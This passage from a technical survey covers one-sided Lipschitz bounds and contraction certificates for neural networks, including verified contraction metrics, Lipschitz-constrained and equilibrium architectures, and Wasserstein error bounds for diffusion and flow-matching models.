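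Training a neural network to represent M is straightforward, but a low loss at sampled points doesn't certify the metric elsewhere. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) verifies the trained metric with α,β-CROWN, a tool that bounds the outputs of neural networks. The tool computes linear bounds on a box and splits the box if they are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound. Because the systems move in discrete steps, the condition is that each step shrinks the distance between nearby points. Checking this doesn't require a Jacobian, so the method works for ReLU controllers.

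Li and colleagues tested four systems with two state variables each. For each one, they first certified a region that trajectories can't leave, and then measured how much of it the contraction certificate covered:

| System | Covered by the neural metric | Covered by a constant metric | Verification time, neural metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31% | 62 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator, reversed | 100% | 34% | 109 s |
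| Polynomial system | 93% | 14% | 290 s |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 89% | none | 5.8 hours |

A neural metric may be less necessary than the comparison suggests, because Li and colleagues took each constant metric from a Lyapunov function without searching for the best one. Preciado found that simple constant metrics were enough in two of his tests. The field above can be proved to contract at the required rate of 0.4 on the whole square by using the diagonal matrix with entries 12 and 1 as a constant metric.

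Both Davydov, and Harapanahalli and colleagues, include the certificate in training, so that training also narrows the intervals. Davydov trained a pendulum controller with two hidden layers of 16 units and a metric network with two hidden layers of 32. Training began on a tiny region split into 256 boxes, which was enlarged whenever all the boxes passed. After 20,000 epochs, the certified region covered angles up to 160 degrees from upright and angular velocities up to 5.33 radians per second. Davydov sets c = 0 in the condition, which by itself proves only that distances in the metric don't grow. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller and a metric for a quadrotor with ten state variables and certified a ten-dimensional box, with under 10 minutes of training.

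These two certificates apply only while trajectories stay in the box. Preciado points out that the path connecting the two trajectories must also stay inside as the flow carries it along. His polynomial example doesn't meet this condition, because a trajectory that starts at the corner (2, 2) leaves the square immediately.

### The cost of covering a region

Preciado's first verifier evaluates the contraction condition on a grid. To cover the gaps between grid points, it uses a two-sided Lipschitz constant of the largest eigenvalue as a function of x, divided by a measure of the metric's size. The value at each grid point must be below zero by at least this constant times the largest distance from any point to its nearest grid point. A loose two-sided bound can therefore make a valid one-sided certificate fail.

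With a polynomial metric, a grid of four million points certified 19 of 20 training runs in two dimensions. Preciado estimates that four dimensions would require 2.4×10¹¹ points and six would require 4.1×10¹⁷ if the ratio of margin to Lipschitz bound stayed the same.

Splitting only the boxes that fail is much faster. On three of the metrics that had passed the grid test, Preciado's adaptive verifier needed between 47 and 121 boxes and about 0.1 seconds or less, compared with about 3 seconds for the grid. In three dimensions it certified 11 of 20 runs, with a median of about 10,000 boxes, and the other nine were inconclusive. Preciado also trained neural metrics for the two-machine power system, where the outcome depended on the size of the region. With his main training method, all 20 runs passed on a square of half-width 0.25, and none passed at 0.5 or 0.75. With eight times as many boxes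 allowed, the verifier certified only two more runs, both at 0.5.

A certificate for a learned model can also carry over to the real system, but even small model errors use up the margin quickly. Preciado fitted a quadratic model to trajectories and certified it with a margin of 0.005. The model's velocities and their derivatives were both accurate to about 0.0005, but these errors used up 95% of the margin. Bounding the error in the derivatives required knowing the true system, which is rarely known in practice.

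### Comparing the methods

If the arithmetic is sound, a bound that passes any of these checks is valid, though a bound that fails may still be true. Because of rounding errors, a semidefinite solver can return multipliers that slightly violate the inequality, so one has to check the final matrix separately. Preciado rounds every interval outwards to rule out such errors.

| Method | Bound for the ReLU example | Main cost | Largest case |
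| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix inequality (Hashemi and colleagues) | 4.52 | about the fourth power of the number of hidden units | 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, for L only |
| Metzler majorant (Davydov) | 5, or 4.52 if split along the axes | number of boxes, exponential in the state dimension | 2 states, 32 hidden units in the controller |
| Corner checks (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 5, or 4.52 if split along the axes | 2^d eigenvalue computations per box | 10 states |
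| Branch and bound (Li and colleagues) | not applicable | number of boxes | 2 states and a neural controller |
| Adaptive boxes (Preciado) | not applicable | number of boxes | 3 states, polynomial metric |

In the experiments with controllers, the equations of motion are known and the networks supply only the controller and the metric. An image generator is much harder to certify because the network is the entire vector field. For a greyscale image of 256×256 pixels, the corner check would need 2^65,536 eigenvalue computations. The matrix inequality avoids this exponential growth, but its matrix would have more than four billion entries even before counting hidden units.

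## Can a network be built so that its one-sided constant is known in advance?

A designer can restrict a network's weights so that an upper bound on osL holds whatever values training produces. The bound holds for every activation pattern, so no search over patterns is needed. The true constant may still be lower than the bound, and the restriction prevents the network from representing some functions.

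### Using the same matrix twice

The two-layer field f(x) = −Wᵀφ(Wx + b), where φ applies a non-decreasing activation to each coordinate, has osL(f) ≤ 0 for every W and b. It has the form Wᵀg(Wx) with g(z) = −φ(z + b), so by the earlier rule for such compositions, osL(f) ≤ 0 if osL(g) ≤ 0. The condition on g holds because each coordinate of g depends only on the matching coordinate of z and never increases with it.

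Subtracting cx from the field lowers the bound on osL from 0 to −c. Adding Bx, where B is an antisymmetric matrix, leaves osL unchanged, so the field can also include a fixed rotation. The bound is not always exact. For example, the field −x = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) has this form with c = 0, which gives a bound of 0, but its osL is −1.

This design is no more restrictive than the matrix inequality from the previous section. To certify ν = 0 for a field W₁φ(W₀x + b), that inequality requires a matrix with a zero block on its diagonal and no positive eigenvalue. The other entries in that block's rows must then also be zero, which forces W₁ = −W₀ᵀT for some positive diagonal T. For ReLU, absorbing T into the weights gives −Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) again.

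### Convex-potential layers

The field −Wᵀφ(Wx + b) is minus the gradient of a convex function, the potential. Meunier and colleagues turn one Euler step along it into a layer,

x ↦ x − hWᵀφ(Wx + b), with h = 2/‖W‖².

The general Euler condition h < 2c/L² permits no step at all here, because c = 0. But if the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1, a sharper argument works. Let Δ be the difference between two inputs and q the resulting change in the hidden units' outputs. Each q_i lies between 0 and (WΔ)_i, so q·WΔ ≥ |q|², and

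|Δ − hWᵀq|² = |Δ|² − 2h q·WΔ + h²|Wᵀq|² ≤ |Δ|² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)|q|².

The layer therefore has L ≤ 1 whenever h ≤ 2/‖W‖².

With a single ReLU unit, no bias and a weight vector w of length 1, the layer is x − 2w·ReLU(w·x). It reflects points on one side of a plane onto the other side and leaves the rest unchanged, like folding a sheet of paper. For w = (1, 0), it maps (x₁, x₂) to (−|x₁|, x₂).

A stack of such layers still has L ≤ 1, and padding with zeros or dropping coordinates changes the dimension without raising the bound. Meunier and colleagues compute ‖W‖ by power iteration, with one iteration per training step and 100 before certification. Power iteration approaches ‖W‖ from below, so an unfinished run makes h slightly too large, and the layer can then stretch distances a little. (They describe computing this norm as NP-hard, but that is true only of some other operator norms.)

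They tested the layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their largest network, with 120 convolutional and 15 fully connected layers, classified 78.5% of test images correctly. It had certificates for 64.4% of the images against perturbations of length 36/255 and for 33.0% at length 108/255. A network with 20 orthogonal layers, which preserve distances exactly, reached 78.0%, 62.7% and 30.3% on the same three measures. With additional training techniques, a similar network had certificates for 36.0% at length 108/255 but classified only 76.3% of unperturbed images correctly.

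The certificates are probably pessimistic because each layer can shrink distances, so the constant of the whole network may be well below 1. Meunier and colleagues suggest this as one reason their networks compared much better with competitors under actual attacks than on certificates. At a perturbation length of 0.8, their smallest network was more than ten percentage points ahead of one with ten orthogonal layers.

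### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network computes its hidden state z by solving the equation

z = φ(Wz + Ux + b),

where x is the input and U holds the input weights. This is like passing z through infinitely many identical layers. The equation need not have exactly one solution. For example, z = ReLU(2z − 1) has the solutions 0 and 1, and z = ReLU(2z + 1) has none.

If some norm of W is below 1, and φ doesn't increase that norm, each application of the right-hand side brings two states closer, so there is exactly one solution and plain iteration finds it. It is enough, however, for the Euclidean logarithmic norm μ(W) to be below 1. Suppose μ(W) ≤ 1 − m with m > 0, and let the solutions for two inputs differ by Δz when the inputs differ by Δx. With slopes between 0 and 1,

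Δz·(WΔz + UΔx − Δz) ≥ 0.

Since Δz·WΔz ≤ (1 − m)|Δz|², this gives m|Δz|² ≤ Δz·UΔx, and so |Δz| ≤ (‖U‖/m)|Δx|. Any two solutions for the same input are therefore equal. This bound also limits the two-sided Lipschitz constant of the map from x to z, which is necessary for a classifier's certificate.

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, prove that a solution exists as well, and show that μ(W) ≤ 1 − m exactly when

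W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

for some matrices A and B. The term AᵀA can only lower the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, and B − Bᵀ has no symmetric part. Training can adjust A and B freely, without ever checking a constraint.

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, use the ℓ∞ norm instead. Its logarithmic norm μ∞(W) is the largest row sum of W, with absolute values taken only off the diagonal. To keep μ∞(W) ≤ γ, they start from any matrix T, subtract from each diagonal entry the sum of the absolute values in its row, and add γ. For example, with γ = 0.9, T = [[2, −1], [3, 0]] becomes W = [[−0.1, −1], [3, −2.1]], and both row sums, computed with those absolute values, are 0.9.

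The conditions on the norms and logarithmic norms accept different matrices:

| W | Euclidean norm | ℓ∞ norm | μ(W) | μ∞(W) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [[−3, 0.5], [0.5, −3]] | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| [[0, 4], [−4, 0]] | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| [[−5, 5.9], [0, 0.9]] | 7.8 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

None of the three matrices has a norm below 1, but each has at least one logarithmic norm below 1, so all three give exactly one solution for every input. A unique equilibrium is a weaker property than contraction. For example, the second matrix is the rotation from the previous section, for which no weighted Euclidean norm makes the recurrent network z′ = −z + φ(Wz + u) contract.

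*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) builds a larger family of networks by using a weighted dot product, which allows more matrices. The argument above still works if each coordinate has its own positive weight, because each term of the dot product is non-negative on its own. The third matrix then passes a Euclidean test too, as does every W with μ∞(W) < 1.

The margin m also protects against small errors in the weights. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies the effect of rounding the weights of Winston and Kolter's networks to save memory. If rounding adds an error matrix E, μ(W + E) is at most 1 − m + ‖E‖, so the equation still has exactly one solution as long as ‖E‖ < m.

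### Finding the equilibrium

Knowing that a solution exists doesn't mean that plain iteration finds it. Take the first matrix in the table with ReLU and Ux + b = (3.5, 3.5), where the solution is (1, 1). Starting from zero, plain iteration jumps back and forth between (0, 0) and (3.5, 3.5). Jafarpour and colleagues use the damped iteration

z ← (1 − α)z + αφ(Wz + Ux + b),

which is an Euler step of size α for the recurrent network. In the ℓ∞ norm it converges for every α up to 1/(1 + a), where −a is the most negative diagonal entry of W, or a = 0 if there is none. With α = 1/4, both coordinates go from 0 to 0.875, 0.984 and 0.998.

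In the Euclidean case, Winston and Kolter apply the damping inside the activation and need a step size α of at most 2m/‖I − W‖², so the limit again depends on a two-sided constant. In one trained network, this iteration failed for α above 0.125, and they observed that ‖I − W‖ grows during training. They therefore preferred Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for every α > 0 but requires inverting a matrix built from W.

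When they used a general-purpose root finder instead of the splitting method, training diverged within a few epochs, with or without the restriction on W. With the splitting method, their best network of about 170,000 parameters reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.9% for an augmented neural ODE, a learned differential equation with extra state variables. A larger network trained on augmented data reached 89.0%.

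The weaker condition improved accuracy only slightly in a direct comparison by Jafarpour and colleagues. On handwritten digits, networks with 100 hidden units averaged 97.21% accuracy when the ℓ∞ norm of W was limited to at most 0.95, and 97.72% when only μ∞(W) was. The Euclidean version reached 97.62%.

A designer may want a recurrent network to contract as well as have a unique equilibrium. Setting B = 0 in Winston and Kolter's formula makes W symmetric, with no eigenvalue above 1 − m. If 0 < m < 1, the network then contracts at rate m in a weighted Euclidean norm, by the result of Centorrino and colleagues. The drawback is that W can no longer have an antisymmetric part.

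### Monotone and bi-Lipschitz networks

Deeper blocks can have a known one-sided constant too. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, build maps F(x) = μx + H(x), where μ is now a positive number. Every hidden layer of H receives the input x directly and also feeds directly into the output. If z collects the outputs of all hidden units, then

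z = φ(Wz + Ux + b) and H(x) = Yz, up to a constant.

This looks like an equilibrium network, but W only connects each layer to the next, so one forward pass computes z. They require a positive diagonal matrix Λ for which

Y = UᵀΛ and 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (2/γ)YᵀY has no negative eigenvalue.

To see what this achieves, multiply each unit's slope inequality by its entry in Λ and add them up. The two conditions then give

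Δx·ΔH ≥ |ΔH|²/γ.

So H is monotone and its two-sided constant is at most γ, which gives osL(−F) ≤ −μ and L(F) ≤ μ + γ. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester also give formulas that turn unconstrained parameters into weights satisfying both conditions, and these formulas can produce all such weights. Their networks have about 1.5 times as many parameters as comparable networks that limit the norm of each layer.

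As with other one-sided bounds, composing such blocks does not preserve the guarantee. A rotation by 80 degrees is strongly monotone, but applying it twice gives a rotation by 160 degrees, which is not. Composition does preserve bounds on how much distances can change. If each block stretches every distance by a factor between μ_k and ν_k, the whole network stretches it by a factor between the product of the μ_k and the product of the ν_k. A map with positive lower and upper bounds of this kind is called bi-Lipschitz, and it is invertible.

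BiLipNet alternates these blocks with orthogonal maps. It suits tasks that need an invertible map, but if it were used as a vector field, the only useful bound on its osL would be the two-sided one.

### Changing a trained network as little as possible

Instead of choosing a restricted architecture, one can train an ordinary field and then correct it. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, do this for image classifiers whose middle part follows x′ = σ(Ax + b) for one unit of time, with 64 state variables. They use an activation with slopes between 0.1 and 1, so the earlier bound of Guglielmi and colleagues becomes

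osL ≤ δ*(A) = max μ(DA),

where μ is again the Euclidean logarithmic norm and D runs over the diagonal matrices with entries between 0.1 and 1. For a chosen target δ, they look for the smallest change to A that lowers this maximum to δ.

The inner level of their algorithm keeps the size of the change fixed and adjusts its direction to reduce all eigenvalues above δ. The outer level increases the size until no eigenvalue exceeds δ. Each stage also requires finding the worst D, which is the one that maximizes the largest eigenvalue. Because this eigenvalue is a convex function of D, some D with every entry equal to 0.1 or 1 maximizes it, but with 64 units there are 2⁶⁴ of these. The algorithm instead sets each entry according to the sign of the eigenvalue's derivative and repeats until no entry changes. Like the earlier gradient search, this can miss the worst D, so reaching the target does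 not certify the bound.

After correcting A, they keep it fixed and retrain the other layers, with limits on their norms. The whole procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary training. They compared the results with the original network and with one that uses the field −Aᵀσ(Ax + b). The table gives the percentage of correctly classified test images, first without an attack and then with a one-step attack that can change each pixel by the stated amount:

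| Images | Attack size | Original | Corrected A | −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.10 | 97.7 / 14.3 | 97.7 / 61.9 | 90.2 / 55.6 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.05 | 88.2 / 18.0 | 88.4 / 50.5 | 83.3 / 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 74.6 / 37.5 | 76.2 / 51.5 | 75.2 / 46.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.010 | 91.7 / 36.0 | 92.2 / 59.7 | 90.7 / 55.3 |

The correction seems to cost no accuracy, but this is misleading. De Marinis and colleagues chose the best δ separately for each attack size, so the two numbers in a cell for the corrected network can come from different networks. De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, give the digit results for each δ:

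| Target δ | Bound on the flow's stretching, e^δ | No attack | Attack of size 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.4 | 97.7% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 97.7% | 27.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 96.8% | 55.8% |
| −0.4 | 0.67 | 95.7% | 60.8% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 93.1% | 55.2% |
| −2 | 0.14 | 90.3% | 54.1% |

The original network has δ* ≈ 4.65, so its flow could stretch distances by a factor of about 105. The contraction setting with the best accuracy under this attack lowers accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points, and stronger contraction reduces both accuracies. Attacks stronger than this one-step method could reduce accuracy under attack further.

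At δ = 0 the corrected network reaches 96.8% accuracy on clean digits, while the field −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), which also has osL ≤ 0, reaches 90.2%. Most of the second field's lost accuracy therefore seems to come from its architecture rather than from the limit on osL. One possible cause is that its Jacobian is always symmetric, so the field can't rotate.

### What such networks can't approximate

A limit on L by itself does not rule out any classifier with a finite constant, because the classifier's scores can be scaled down to meet the limit without changing its predictions or certified radii. The limit does restrict what a network can fit when the output values themselves matter. For example, suppose a network has L ≤ 5 and the target is 10x on the interval from −1 to 1. The target rises by 20 across the interval, but the network can rise by at most 10, so a network of any size is wrong by at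 least 5 at one end.

De Marinis, Murari and colleagues prove a more general version for a neural ODE between two linear layers. If they limit only the flow's two-sided constant, the networks can still approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, because the linear layers can make up for the lost stretching. The same is true if they fix only the norms of the linear layers. Doing both removes this ability. They also show that changing A to A + Δ, with all other weights kept the same, raises the worst error on the region by at most

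C‖Δ‖(e^δ − 1)/δ,

where C is the largest length of the hidden state along the original trajectories. This is the earlier bound for a model with a velocity error of C‖Δ‖. It can overstate the loss, since retraining the other layers recovers some accuracy.

Meunier and colleagues left open which functions with L ≤ 1 a stack of convex-potential layers can approximate. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that networks built from Euler steps of this kind can approximate every such function with a single output if width and depth are unlimited. With suitably constrained linear maps between the steps, a fixed width is enough. These theorems guarantee that an approximating network exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it.

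Vector fields lose more than functions with a single output do. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = (−x₁, −x₂ + sin x₁).

The symmetric part of the Jacobian of f has eigenvalues −1 ± |cos x₁|/2, so osL = −1/2 and the field contracts. The antisymmetric part varies with x₁. A field −Wᵀφ(Wx + b) + Bx with antisymmetric B has a Jacobian whose antisymmetric part is the same everywhere, and adding more gradient terms doesn't change that. No such field can approximate f closely over a large region, because the values of a field along a closed curve determine its average rotation inside the curve. The deeper blocks of Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester avoid this particular limit, since the connections between their hidden layers let the antisymmetric part vary from point to point.

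## What do looser constants cost in guarantees for diffusion and flow models?

Diffusion and flow models generate images, sound or molecules by following a learned vector field, so a guarantee that tracks how far their trajectories drift apart contains the same exponentials as one for any other learned differential equation. How much a loose constant weakens the guarantee depends on the data. Replacing the one-sided constant with the two-sided one can raise a factor of 1 to 100 or far more if the data are thin in some directions, but both constants give extremely large factors if the data form well-separated clusters.

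### Generating samples from noise

A diffusion model starts from a process that gradually turns data into noise. A common choice is dX = −X dt + √2 dW, which shrinks a data point towards zero while a continuous random walk W perturbs it. After time t, the point X₀ becomes e^(−t)X₀ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − e^(−2t), and for large t its distribution p_t is almost a standard Gaussian. The score s(t, x) is the gradient of log p_t at x and points towards denser regions of noisy data. To generate a sample, a program draws Gaussian noise and runs the process backwards from time T to time 0. The program can follow a deterministic equation, the probability-flow ODE, with velocity x + s(t, x) in reversed time, or a stochastic one with drift x + 2s(t, x) and fresh noise at every step. The true score is unknown, so a neural network learns an approximation from noisy copies of the training data.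 Flow matching instead trains a network on the velocities of paths that join noise samples to data points.

Many guarantees for diffusion models use total variation or relative entropy to measure how much the generated distribution differs from the data. For the stochastic sampler, such guarantees can avoid the exponential. Guarantees that follow individual trajectories use a Wasserstein distance instead. W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance within pairs that can be achieved by matching samples of one distribution with samples of the other. W₁ uses the average distance. If the true and the learned sampler start from the same noise, their end points form one such matching, so a bound on how far the two trajectories drift apart also bounds the Wasserstein distance.

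### Bounds with either constant

The typical bound is

distance ≤ learning error × exp(∫ constant dt).

Benton, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2023), in *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods*, prove a two-sided version for flow matching, where time runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (data):

W₂ ≤ ε·exp(∫₀¹ L_t dt).

Here L_t is the two-sided constant of the learned field at time t, and ε² is the mean squared velocity error along the true paths, integrated over time.

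In their proof, a velocity error at time s changes the end point by that error times the derivative of the learned flow from s to 1. They bound the growth of this derivative by the norm of the Jacobian. The largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part works just as well, and gives

W₂ ≤ ∫₀¹ exp(∫ₛ¹ osL_r dr)·ε_s ds,

where ε_s is the root-mean-square velocity error at time s. The exponential has to stay inside the integral because osL can be negative, and an error made near the end has little time to shrink.

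Kwon, Fan and Lee (2022), in *Score-based Generative Modeling Secretly Minimizes the Wasserstein Distance*, had already used a one-sided constant for the stochastic sampler. For a noising process with drift f and noise strength g, their bound is

W₂ ≤ ∫₀ᵀ g²·I(t)·ε_t dt + I(T)·W₂(p_T, q_T), with I(t) = exp ∫₀ᵗ (L_f + g²L_s) dr.

L_f is the two-sided constant of f, L_s is the one-sided constant of the learned score, ε_t is now the root-mean-square score error, and q_T is the noise distribution the sampler starts from. For the process above, L_f = 1 and g² = 2, so errors shrink whenever L_s is below −1/2. A longer noising time T brings p_T closer to q_T but can also increase I(T). Kwon and colleagues left open whether the bound converges in general.

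The bound held throughout training in experiments on three two-dimensional datasets. This was an easy test, since the ten noising steps shrank the data by at most 5%, whereas an image model adds noise until almost nothing of the original data is left.

The exponential is sometimes unavoidable. Kunkel (2025), in *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees*, compares the fields λx and λx + ε on the real line. After one unit of time, the distributions they generate are a distance (ε/λ)(e^λ − 1) apart. With ε = 0.01, this distance is about 22 for λ = 10 but only 0.001 for λ = −10, although the two-sided constant L is 10 in both cases. The example justifies an exponential of the one-sided constant, but not of L. Kunkel notes that a one-sided assumption would be enough for the W₁ bound in the same paper, but keeps the two-sided one for consistency with earlier work.

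Samples can be good even when the bound is large because, as Kunkel also points out, different fields can generate the same distribution. For example, a field that rotates the plane at speed 100 leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, as does a zero field. If the true field is zero, the velocity error is about 141. The true distance between the generated distributions is 0, while the one-sided bound is 141 and the two-sided bound is 141·e¹⁰⁰.

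### A Gaussian with one thin direction

Take two-dimensional Gaussian data with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 10⁻⁴ in the second. Under the noising process dX = −X dt + √2 dW, the first variance stays at 1 and the second becomes

v_t = 1 − 0.9999·e^(−2t).

The score in each direction is −x divided by the variance. The reversed probability-flow field x + s therefore has slope 0 in the first direction and 1 − 1/v_t in the second. The second slope is close to 0 at high noise and falls to −9,999 as t reaches 0.

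So osL = 0 at every time, and L = 1/v_t − 1. Since v_t changes at rate 2(1 − v_t), we can write L as v_t′/(2v_t), which gives

∫₀ᵀ L dt = ½ ln(v_T/v₀) ≈ ln 100.

| Constant in the exponent | Amplification factor | Value for T = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided | 1 | 1 |
| Two-sided, integrated over time | √(v_T/v₀) | 100 |
| Two-sided, maximum over time | exp(9,999·T) | about 10^21,712 |

The true flow leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second by a factor of 100. The factor of 1 is therefore exact, while the integrated two-sided constant gives a factor of 100 because it doesn't distinguish shrinking from stretching. If the variance of the second coordinate were 10⁻⁸, the two-sided factor would be 10,000.

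The last row corresponds to a theorem by Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden that uses one Lipschitz constant for all times. Benton and colleagues improve on it by letting the constant vary with time. They also show that, for the true field, the integral of L grows only logarithmically as Gaussian smoothing decreases, so the factor grows polynomially rather than exponentially.

The noise schedule accounts for most of the difference between the last two rows. Suppose a flow shrinks the standard deviation of the thin direction as 100^(−t) between t = 0 and t = 1. Its slope is then −4.6 at every time, so the maximum over time gives the same factor of 100 as the integral. No schedule can reduce the two-sided factor below 100, because every schedule has to shrink that direction by a factor of 100. Kunkel studies how L depends on the schedule in general and finds conditions on the data under which a suitable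 schedule keeps L bounded.

For the stochastic sampler, the one-sided constant is better still. The largest eigenvalue of the score's Jacobian is −1, so I(t) = e^(−t). A score error of ε at all times contributes at most 2ε to the distance, however large T is, whereas the deterministic bound grows as εT. Replacing L_s with the two-sided constant of the score raises I(5) from 0.0067 to about 3.3×10¹⁰.

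### Why the gap comes from contraction

An exact score is a gradient field, so its Jacobian is symmetric, and adding x to the score keeps it symmetric. For exact scores, the gap between L and osL therefore comes entirely from negative eigenvalues. A trained network's Jacobian need not be symmetric, so it can also include rotation, which can widen the gap.

Large negative eigenvalues are likely for images, which are thought to lie near a surface of much lower dimension than pixel space. Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, analyse flow matching when the data lie exactly on such a surface and training uses optimal transport, the matching that defines W₂, to pair noise with data. Near the end of the flow, a small displacement perpendicular to the surface shrinks in proportion to 1 − t, while a displacement along the surface settles at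 a finite size.

The perpendicular slope is therefore −1/(1 − t), so L is at least 1/(1 − t). The integral of L up to time 1 − δ is at least ln(1/δ). Stopping at δ = 0.001 gives a two-sided factor of at least 1,000, even though the motion pulls samples onto the surface.

### Two clusters

The one-sided constant helps much less when the data have separate clusters. Suppose one-dimensional data form two equal Gaussian clusters at m and −m, each with variance v₀, where m² + v₀ = 1. The reversed probability flow keeps a trajectory that starts at 0 exactly where it is, but sends its neighbours on either side to different clusters. The slope is largest at 0. Integrating it over all noise levels gives the factor

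√v₀·exp(m²/(2v₀)).

This is the exact derivative of the true flow at 0, so no bound on the flow's two-sided constant can be lower.

| Data | Factor with osL | Factor with L, integrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Gaussian, standard deviations 1 and 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Clusters at ±0.95, standard deviation 0.32 | 28 | 35 |
| Clusters at ±0.995, standard deviation 0.1 | 3.1×10²⁰ | 3.8×10²⁰ |

For the clusters, using L instead of osL increases the factor by only 21%, because the positive slope between the clusters dominates both constants. The factor of 3.1×10²⁰ is correct as a worst case but gives little information about typical samples. Fewer than one generated point in a million lands within 0.5 of the midpoint, and a bound that averaged over trajectories could account for this.

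Some guarantees apply only to data without separate clusters. *Wasserstein Convergence Guarantees for a General Class of Score-Based Generative Models* (Gao, Nguyen and Zhu, 2023) assumes strongly log-concave data, meaning that the curvature of −log p₀ is at least some fixed positive amount everywhere. Such data have a single peak, and the reversed stochastic process contracts. Gao and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but note that W₂ guarantees with polynomial rates often need some form of log-concavity.

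### How regular is the true score?

Stéphanovitch (2025), in *Regularity of the score function in generative models*, proves a one-sided bound without requiring log-concavity. The theorem assumes a data density of the form exp(−u + a), where u is strongly convex and a is a rougher perturbation. Nearby points must satisfy |a(x) − a(y)| ≤ K|x − y|^β for some β between 0 and 1, with β = 1 allowed. In addition, either the data are bounded, or the curvature of u is bounded above, or a is bounded. Then, for the noising process above, the largest eigenvalue of the score's Jacobian is at most

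C·e^(−2t)(1 + t^(β/2−1)) − 1

at every x.

In the probability-flow field x + s, the −1 cancels the contribution of x. The remainder may become infinite as t approaches 0, but its integral is finite. For β = 1, the integral is about 1.75·C, so the amplification factor is at most exp(1.75·C) for every T. For the stochastic sampler, whose drift is x + 2s, the one-sided constant approaches −1 at high noise. This also resolves the tension Kwon and colleagues found between T and I(T), provided the learned score is as regular as the true one.

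A finite factor can still be huge. The constant C depends on β, K, the convexity of u and the dimension, and Stéphanovitch doesn't try to optimise its dependence on dimension. The two narrow clusters in the table satisfy the theorem's conditions with β = 1 and K ≈ 99.5. Their true factor is 3.1×10²⁰, so C must be at least 27 here.

No comparable two-sided bound exists for bounded data. Stéphanovitch proves that for such data the norm of the score's Jacobian grows at least as fast as 1/t as t approaches 0, so its integral is infinite. Cont (2026), in *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations*, gives an example with data uniform on [−1, 1] and Brownian motion, dX = dW, as the noising process. Outside the interval, the slope of the score is close to −1/t at low noise. The log-density of the noisy data is concave, so the slope is never positive, and a reversed flow that stops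 at time δ has a one-sided factor of at most 1. The two-sided factor is √(T/δ), which is 1,000 for T = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

One-sided regularity also leads to statistical guarantees. *Generalization bounds for score-based generative models* (2025) uses it to show that, for a class of smooth densities, a score-based model trained on n samples approaches the data distribution in W₁ at the best rate any estimator can achieve. This rate follows from properties of the true score and a suitably chosen class of networks.

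*Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Stéphanovitch, 2026) extends the theory to flow matching and to samplers that take N finite steps. The one-sided constant controls how errors grow from step to step, but the error within an Euler step still depends on the two-sided constant and on how fast the field changes with time. The W₂ error from the steps is of order √d/N in d dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, whereas several earlier bounds for diffusion models were of order √(d/N). For a greyscale image with 65,536 pixels and 1,000 steps, √d/N is about 0.26 and √(d/N) is about 8.1, leaving out constants.

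### The learned field is a different field

The sampler uses the network that approximates the true score. This network can be less regular than the true score, because a small training error does not bound the network's derivatives.

The stability result in Stéphanovitch's 2025 paper allows the bound to use either the learned field's constant or the true field's. But if it uses the true field's constant, the bound contains the error at states that the learned sampler visits, where there may be no training data. The same is true of the step-by-step models of Asadi and colleagues. Benton and colleagues choose the learned field's constant for this reason, and suggest training only over networks as regular as the true field.

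Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Benton and colleagues explain that without one, a learned field could quickly move its trajectories into a tiny region that the true process almost never enters, where the field could be badly wrong without noticeably increasing the training error.

But a large constant can also be harmless. Suppose the data are a standard Gaussian, so that the true probability-flow field is zero, and the learned field is 0.001·sin(10⁶x). The velocity error is at most 0.001, but the slope reaches 1,000, so the Lipschitz and one-sided Lipschitz constants both give a factor of exp(5,000) for T = 5. No trajectory actually moves more than about 3×10⁻⁶, because the velocity is zero at points that far apart and trajectories cannot cross them.

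Most papers assume the regularity they need. Stéphanovitch's 2026 paper compares 13 earlier W₂ guarantees, and seven of them impose regularity on the true or the learned field without proving that the true field has it. The other six either impose no such condition or require only that the learned field have the regularity proved for the true field. *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions* (2026) assumes a two-sided bound for every network in its class, and *Generative bootstrap processes* (2026) assumes a fixed two-sided bound over the whole time interval.

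Other recent papers assume a one-sided bound. Fukumizu and colleagues include one among the conditions for their convergence result for trained networks. Nemeth (2026), in *Hypergraph Generation via Structured Stochastic Diffusion*, assumes one for a model that generates networks whose links can join more than two nodes. If κ is the one-sided constant of the learned drift, errors grow by at most the factor

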